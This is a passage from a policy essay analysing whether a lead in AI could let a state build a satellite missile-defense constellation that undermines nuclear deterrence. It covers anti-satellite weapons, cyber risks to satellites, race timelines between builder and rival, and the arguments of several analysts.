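If the builder is planning a first strike, it can include the anti-satellite weapons among its targets. Mobile launchers might survive, but the Secure World Foundation notes that Nudol appears to use a stationary radar. Without radar, the rival could still fire at a satellite's predicted position, and the weapon's own sensor could correct small errors, but the satellite might escape with even a modest maneuver. The 40-to-1 ratio therefore applies to a rival whose radars and command links still work. After a first strike, the ratio could be much lower, unless the rival had fired on warning or had already destroyed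 part of the constellation in peacetime.

### Flaws in the software

An attack on a satellite's software can disable it without a rocket, and AI already speeds up both attack and defense. Recent wars show that countries are willing to try such attacks. Samson and Brett count 161 cyber operations against the space sector by supporters of both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine from February 2022 to March 2025. The operations targeted 72 organizations, sometimes the wrong ones. For example, when a pro-Russian group called for an attack on ICEYE, a Finnish company that supplied radar images to Ukraine, it gave out the address of a European Space Agency website instead.

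These figures are weak evidence of whether anyone could disable a military satellite, which is harder to reach than a website. But the Secure World Foundation also reports that some communications satellites in high orbit don't encrypt their data, so operators sometimes neglect even basic protection.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) asks whether AI will favor attackers or defenders in general. Lohn collected nine arguments from earlier research for an advantage to each side, along with 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict, and considered how AI might change them. He found 44 likely effects but no single answer, because AI strengthens some of the arguments, weakens others and does not affect the rest. He calls these judgments preliminary.

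Several of the arguments favor the satellite builder, who designs the system and can watch everything that happens on it. The builder can also write software for one purpose, keep it off public networks and refuse every command it doesn't recognize. Attackers need time and have to get through every layer of defense. Other arguments favor the attacker, who needs only one success and can choose when to strike. Defenders also have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems running reliably while they repair them.

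Either side can use AI to search for software flaws. An attacker could have found and exploited the bugs that Claude patched in Anthropic's verification project, because the code was public. The builder of a missile shield can keep its code secret, which gives the builder's AI an advantage in finding flaws unless a spy steals a copy.

Security proofs could increase that advantage by ruling out a whole class of flaws. Because the satellites are identical, the builder only has to prove one program secure to protect them all. But the proof doesn't cover a faulty chip, a dishonest employee or a ground station that sends false commands with a valid key.

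Any flaw that remains is also on every satellite. If each of 7,800 satellites had an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a cyberattack, about 78 would fail, and the rest of the fleet would work almost as well as before. Suppose instead that they all run the same software, and there is a 1 percent chance that the rival knows a flaw that disables it. The average loss is still 78, but there is a 99 percent chance of losing none and a 1 percent chance of losing all 7,800. A government relying on the shield to survive retaliation would have to accept that 1 percent risk.

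The builder could reduce the danger by running four different programs, each on a quarter of the fleet. One flaw would then disable at most a quarter of the satellites, as long as the programs shared no flaws. To keep full capacity after such a loss, the builder would need 10,400 satellites instead of 7,800. The extra 2,600 would cost about $11 billion at $4.3 million each, or $57 billion at the CBO's average price.

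With AI, the additional programs take much less work to write, but it might repeat the same mistake in all four, especially if one model writes them from one specification. The satellites would also still share chips, radio links and an update system. That system lets the builder repair the whole fleet in a day, but a faulty or malicious update could spread just as fast.

The rival can't rely on a secret flaw either. It can't test the attack on the real fleet without revealing it, and the builder might fix the flaw at any time without knowing that the rival had found it. If the builder's AI checks the code continuously, a flaw found in peacetime may be gone before a crisis. A software update to the satellites wouldn't make the rival's missiles useless, so the rival would be reckless to give up missiles, decoys or ground-launched weapons for a cyberattack that it could use only once.

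## How large a lead in AI the builder would need

Decoys, faster-burning missiles and anti-satellite weapons help a rival only if they are ready in time. Even if they cost much less than the satellites they defeat, the builder could win by finishing its constellation before the rival's leaders had agreed on a response. AI speeds up engineering on both sides more than it speeds up flight tests, launches and political decisions, so once engineering gets very fast, who finishes first depends largely on those slower steps.

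### A race with equal AI on both sides

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a builder needs ten years to engineer its constellation, two to test it in flight and three to launch it. The rival responds with faster-burning missiles, which take five years to engineer, one to test and one to put into silos. The rival can't start this work until its leaders notice the constellation and decide what to do.

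Suppose AI makes engineering ten times faster for both states and leaves the other steps unchanged. The table shows when each side would finish, in years after the builder starts its program.

| When the rival notices | Time it takes to decide | Builder, without AI | Rival, without AI | Builder, with AI | Rival, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the builder's first flight test | 1 year | 15 | 18 | 6 | 4.5 |
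| At the start | 1 year | 15 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| At the start | 4 years | 15 | 11 | 6 | 6.5 |

In the first row, an equal speedup takes the builder from winning by three years to losing by a year and a half. The builder has finished its engineering by the first flight test, so AI can't shorten the five years of testing and launching that remain. The rival still has all its engineering to do, and AI cuts that from five years to six months.

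In the last row, AI lets the builder finish first. The rival learns of the constellation at once, but its leaders argue for four years. Without AI, the builder's engineering takes ten years, so the rival still has its new missiles ready before the constellation is complete. With AI, the constellation is complete half a year before the missiles are.

The example also gives a rough idea of the lead the builder would need. In the first row, the rival finishes first if AI makes its engineering more than 2.5 times faster, however much faster the builder's engineering gets. Suppose instead that the rival gets the same AI as the builder, but later, and its engineers work at the old pace until then. It still finishes first if the AI arrives within about three years and eight months of the builder's start. A nine-month lag would not delay the rival, because its leaders would not yet have made their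 decision. In the last row, the builder needs no lead.

The lead a builder would need depends heavily on when its rival notices the defense. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a missile defense makes physical changes that other states can see, which gives them time to respond. By contrast, if a state used AI to get more out of intelligence it already collects, its rivals might not know. Pimpale agrees that boost-phase interceptors would be hard to disguise. He imagines a state hiding orbital bombardment weapons in what looks like a constellation of data centers, and a builder might try the same with interceptors. But it couldn't openly test disguised interceptors against missiles, so it would have to rely on an unproven defense.

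The rival also has to understand what it sees. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney expects China to follow US progress in AI closely, but notes that spying on a technology is easier than predicting its effects. He also points out that gradual progress offers no obvious moment to act. The same is true of a constellation launched a few dozen satellites at a time.

States have sometimes adapted slowly. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green on the Soviet navy, which took too long to make its submarines quieter and change how it used them. So from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could track them better than most people realize, though never well enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

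### What a partly built constellation does

If the builder had only half of the 22,985 satellites needed to defend against China's Hami silo field, about 55 of the field's 110 missiles would still get through in a full attack. China would meanwhile see thousands of interceptors overhead and have to assume that the rest were coming. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that even the three years the Trump administration allowed for Golden Dome would give a rival time to build more warheads or sabotage the unfinished project.

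The first satellites also age while the rest are being launched. If each lasts five years and the launches take three, the oldest will have used more than half their lives when the constellation is complete.

But a builder that plans to strike first needs far fewer satellites. If its first strike leaves 20 of the 110 missiles and it wants two shots at each, it needs about 8,400 satellites, which steady launches would put in orbit in 13 months. In the first row of the table, that is about five months before the rival's new missiles are ready. So if both sides have equally good AI, the builder would win the race, though it would lose if it had to wait for the full constellation.

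The rival's leaders can do this calculation too. They would have strong reasons to put missiles on alert, move launchers out of their garrisons, or shoot down interceptors as they arrive in orbit. A partly built constellation could therefore make war more likely before it could protect anyone from a full salvo.

### Who has the better AI

Estimates of the performance gap between the best US and Chinese models fell during 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In early October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, though China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting Chinese progress.

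By December the gap looked much larger. In *Why Are US Large Models in the Lead Again?*, Qi (2026) compares scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The leading US model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65, and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Part of the change came from a revision of the test in late October, when Artificial Analysis added more software engineering, scientific research and difficult reasoning, and more questions that developers can't see in advance. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the old version and ranks twelfth on the new one.

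Qi, who works in the AI industry, thinks the new version is fairer because it tests whether a model can do complex work by itself. A weapons program would need that ability too, so the larger gap is probably more relevant here.

Measured in time, the lead is still short. Pimpale puts it at seven months and thinks it could easily reverse. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months and links it to US export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Both figures are far below the three years and eight months in the example.

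The lead could grow, because a country with better AI can use it to improve its AI faster. So far, leaks and copying have limited this effect. Pimpale notes that researchers change employers and take secrets with them, and that other developers quickly copied the step-by-step reasoning OpenAI introduced with its o1 model. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using distillation to copy Claude's behavior. US companies are now trying to stop such copying. If they succeed, Chinese developers would have to rely more on their own methods and computing power.

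China could close the gap in a day by stealing a leading model, but it would still need chips to run the model. Delaney thinks a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing even with the same models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. He also cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. If China had a tenth as many chips, it could run only a tenth as many copies of a model. That would matter less to a rival designing one new decoy than to a builder designing satellites, rockets and a command network.

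Sabotaging one company would also do less damage to China's AI industry than to the US industry. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading US developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

Russia has no comparable industry. Pimpale forecasts that it will lag by several years, assuming that its military uses only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because relying on another country's AI services would be a security risk. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. As long as they keep publishing models close to their best, Russia's lag could be closer to one year than several. Russia would still need enough chips, and it would have to worry that someone had tampered with a model's training to make it give bad advice about weapons.

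### From better models to more weapons

A country with better AI models can still take longer to produce a weapon if its manufacturing is slower. Suppose a weapon normally takes five years to design, and then two years to build in the United States but only one in China. If AI makes design ten times faster in the United States and five times faster in China, the United States needs two and a half years in total and China needs two.

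China has shown it can build countermeasures quickly. Analysts discovered in 2021 that it was digging hundreds of missile silos, and Stein and colleagues count 320 in three fields. Pimpale thinks slower progress in AI would favor China, because China would have time to use its stronger industry to make chips and power data centers.

The United States is far ahead of China in launching satellites. Starlink alone has about seven times as many satellites in orbit as China has payloads of all kinds. This lead would help the United States build an orbital defense, but China doesn't need orbital rockets to put new missiles into silos. If China were the builder, it would have to expand its launch capacity enormously, and the United States might have better AI.

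The military also has to learn to use the technology. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals connected to China's armed forces. The articles mainly discuss logistics and finding and hitting targets faster. They also mention a lack of data, weak algorithms and commanders who don't understand AI. The researchers caution that the journals may not reflect what the military does.

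US programs, such as the Next Generation Interceptor, also have long delays. If the Pentagon took three years longer than China to allow AI in its design offices, a nine-month US lead in models would become a lag of more than two years in using them.

### Aschenbrenner's robot factories

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early case that a lead in AI would defeat nuclear deterrence. He argued that superintelligence, AI much more capable than people, could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that robot factories could then make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He thought a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very fast.

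Thousands of interceptors per missile is a reasonable target. With a 45-second release time, the builder needs about 300 interceptors in orbit for each missile at Hami, about 1,800 if the missiles burn for 100 seconds, and about 15,000 if they burn for 60 seconds. A rival could therefore still escape a shield of the size Aschenbrenner describes, but only with missiles that burn out very quickly.

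His claim about the lead is harder to support. Suppose two countries start with equal industries and use robots to build more robot factories, so that output doubles every year. A country two years ahead produces four times as much. But at the low satellite price that Stein and colleagues use, the builder has to spend about 45 times as much as its rival to cancel each new missile. Producing 45 times as much would take five and a half doublings, or a lead of five and a half years. A nine-month lead would be enough only if output doubled every seven weeks.

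The required lead shrinks quickly as interceptors and launches get cheaper. In the cheapest case for the builder, where the ratio is 1.5 and the rival's missiles get no speedup, a seven-month lead would be enough with yearly doubling. If the rival also started with twice the builder's industrial output, the builder would need an extra year of lead.

Aschenbrenner expected growth of tens of percent a year. At 30 percent, output takes more than two and a half years to double. But interceptor production could grow faster than the rest of the economy for a while, and the builder could devote a larger share of its output to the contest than its rival does.

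He also took China seriously as a competitor. He noted that in ten years it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he expected it to steal US algorithms unless American companies greatly improved their security. If that theft happened, the United States wouldn't have the lead his military argument requires.

### Pimpale's two to five years

Pimpale estimates that a state could break out, or disarm its rivals before they adapt, two to five years after it gains a sufficient lead in AI. He allows three to five years to build the missile defense alone. To break out in two years, the builder would therefore have to start on the defense before it had the lead, giving rivals more time to notice.

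He doesn't say how large a lead is sufficient. He expects the leader to keep answering countermeasures faster than the rival devises them, but that depends on what each answer requires. For example, the rival might need two years to engineer each new countermeasure and two to test and install it, while the builder needs two years to engineer new satellites in response and three to test and launch them. If AI makes engineering ten times faster for the builder and three times faster for the rival, each round takes the builder 3.2 years and the rival about 2.7, so the rival stays ahead despite having much worse AI.

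If the builder can respond by updating software, it needs only about two and a half months of engineering and some tests. So Pimpale's expectation is reasonable for tracking missiles and for recognizing decoys that the existing sensors can distinguish. The expectation is much weaker when the rival shortens its missiles' burn times, because the builder must then launch more satellites.

Pimpale acknowledges much of this. He writes that the ability to retaliate "tends to be much easier to maintain than proactive defense." He considers mass production the largest technical uncertainty, because much manufacturing knowledge isn't written down. He also expects a rival with several years' warning to build more missiles, decoys and anti-satellite weapons.

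The rival could also try to slow the builder's AI. Pimpale thinks several kinds of cyberattack together might delay it by several months. Delaney sees about a 25 percent chance that Chinese attacks, or the threat of them, would delay US development of superintelligence by at least six months. In the first row of the table, a six-month delay would move the builder's finish from year 6 to year 6.5. This is a small gain for the rival, and attacks on data centers could start a war.

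### How sure the builder would have to be

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, are more skeptical. They told 80,000 Hours that states have responded to one another's moves for as long as nuclear deterrence has existed, and that AI may only speed up this process. They think the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, they expect periods when those states are vulnerable.

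They don't think the rival needs the best AI to adapt, since many countermeasures are simple. They also think a sudden breakthrough would reach the armed forces slowly, because a military has to test new systems and rewrite its plans. But these delays affect both sides, and they would help the builder if they held up the rival's response more than the builder's launches.

Their other argument is about certainty. A builder that strikes first has to find the submarines, hit the mobile launchers, destroy the silos and stop whatever is left. If each step has an independent 95 percent chance of success, all four succeed 81 percent of the time. Even at 99 percent each, the chance of failure is 4 percent, and the builder can't rehearse the whole operation. Lalwani asks whether a US president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty.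 Winter-Levy adds that the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union when no other country had nuclear weapons.

How certain a government needs to be depends on the damage it would accept. Winter-Levy describes a long disagreement among nuclear strategists about this. Many academics think a first strike is pointless if even a tenth of the enemy's weapons survive. US policy has long favored limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that takes the second view can accept a less reliable shield, and so needs a smaller lead in AI.

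Coercion may also require less certainty than war. A builder that only makes threats doesn't have to rely on the shield to protect its cities unless the rival refuses to yield. The rival's leaders can't be sure that their missiles would get through, and some might give in even if the shield would have failed. Winter-Levy replies that threats against nuclear-armed states have a poor record when those states care strongly about the issue. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries have rarely been able to make North Korea do what they want.

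### The Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative

A rival can defeat a shield without building its own, as the Soviet Union planned to do in the 1980s. Pimpale describes the Soviet response to US missile defense plans as largely "asymmetric," meaning that the Soviets tried to get around the defense. They worked on missiles that burned out sooner, in some cases before leaving the atmosphere, and expanded their stock of warheads. American designers had planned to destroy missiles during boost with lasers, and they responded to the shorter burn times by planning to attack warheads too.

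Countermeasures were attractive because the Soviet side estimated that they would cost a tiny fraction of what the shield would. The rival also doesn't need to match the builder's technology. Soviet engineers could shorten a missile's burn time without being able to make thousands of interceptor satellites, and a state with second-rate AI might be able to do the same today.

The precedent has limits. The United States never deployed the shield, so nobody found out whether the Soviet countermeasures would have worked or been ready in time. The American program also lasted about ten years, which gave Soviet engineers more time than they would have against a constellation that AI helped to finish in six years.

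An asymmetric response can also be expensive for a country that is already paying for a larger arms race. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States used its stronger economy to sustain a race whose costs contributed to the Soviet collapse. AI could give a builder the same advantage if its rival's economy stopped keeping up.

### Why China might keep pace and Russia might not

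*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* applies this reasoning to each nuclear power. China would probably keep pace, because it could use its own AI industry to automate factories and design new weapons. It would only have to keep the United States unsure that a first strike would succeed. That doubt would give China time to strengthen its forces, which would increase the doubt.

This argument is weakest at the start, because China needs a deterrent good enough to protect it through the first few years. If the builder deployed its constellation before China had responded at all, the builder would have no doubts about its defense for China to reinforce. With a lead of seven to nine months, that could happen only if Chinese leaders were very slow to decide, or if the builder needed just a small constellation because a successful first strike had left few missiles to intercept.

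Russia's prospects are worse, according to the essay. It has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the time its weapons give it would help little. As the US and Chinese economies grew, Russia would fall so far behind that it might collapse politically without a war. In the essay's assessment, smaller nuclear powers are weaker still, because they have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries.

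In the example, a Russia without any AI speedup that started its design from nothing would finish its new missiles in year 9, three years after the builder finished its constellation. If it already had a design that needed only one more year of engineering, it would finish in year 5, a year before the builder. Stein and colleagues think highly effective countermeasures are "within easy reach" of both Russia and China. Russia has already tested anti-satellite missiles and small propulsion units for individual warheads, and it can prepare more designs before any builder gains a lead in AI.

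The essay may therefore be too pessimistic about Russia's chances early on. Its argument is more convincing over decades, when Russia would have to keep countering new sensors and larger constellations with a shrinking share of the world's industry. China could change that by giving Russia chips and AI models, and it would have a reason to, since an American shield that had defeated Russia's missiles could be used against China's next.

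### Weapons that arrive by sea, by air or in a truck

Even a perfect orbital shield stops only missiles. Winter-Levy mentions underwater drones that a submarine could release near a port, and small nuclear devices that a state could smuggle into enemy territory before a war. He compares smuggling such devices to Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with weapons it had smuggled deep into Russia. Stealth bombers are another possibility.

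These weapons can be slow, because retaliation doesn't have to arrive quickly to deter an attack. Russia's Poseidon drone could reportedly travel at up to 100 knots, or about 185 kilometers an hour. At that speed, it would take almost two days to cover 8,000 kilometers, compared with about half an hour for a missile.

Pimpale doesn't consider Poseidon a major threat. It can reach only coastal targets, so the builder could place sonar near its large ports and destroy the drone with ordinary torpedoes. He adds that a builder able to find Russia's missile submarines could probably find its drones the same way. These defenses are plausible, but the builder would have to finish them too before it could rely on the shield. Installing sonar that can find submarines across an ocean takes years.

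Pimpale takes a cruder threat more seriously. A state could build nuclear bombs designed to spread as much fallout as possible, set them off on its own territory, and let the wind carry some of the fallout abroad. No missile defense could stop this. But most of the fallout would land nearby and kill the state's own people, so its enemies might not believe the threat.

A smuggled nuclear weapon deters the builder only if the builder knows or strongly suspects that it exists. Once the rival reveals the weapon, the builder can start searching ports, warehouses and trucks, and AI would help with the search. The rival also couldn't guard the weapon properly, and if the builder found it in peacetime, the builder might treat the smuggling as an act of war.
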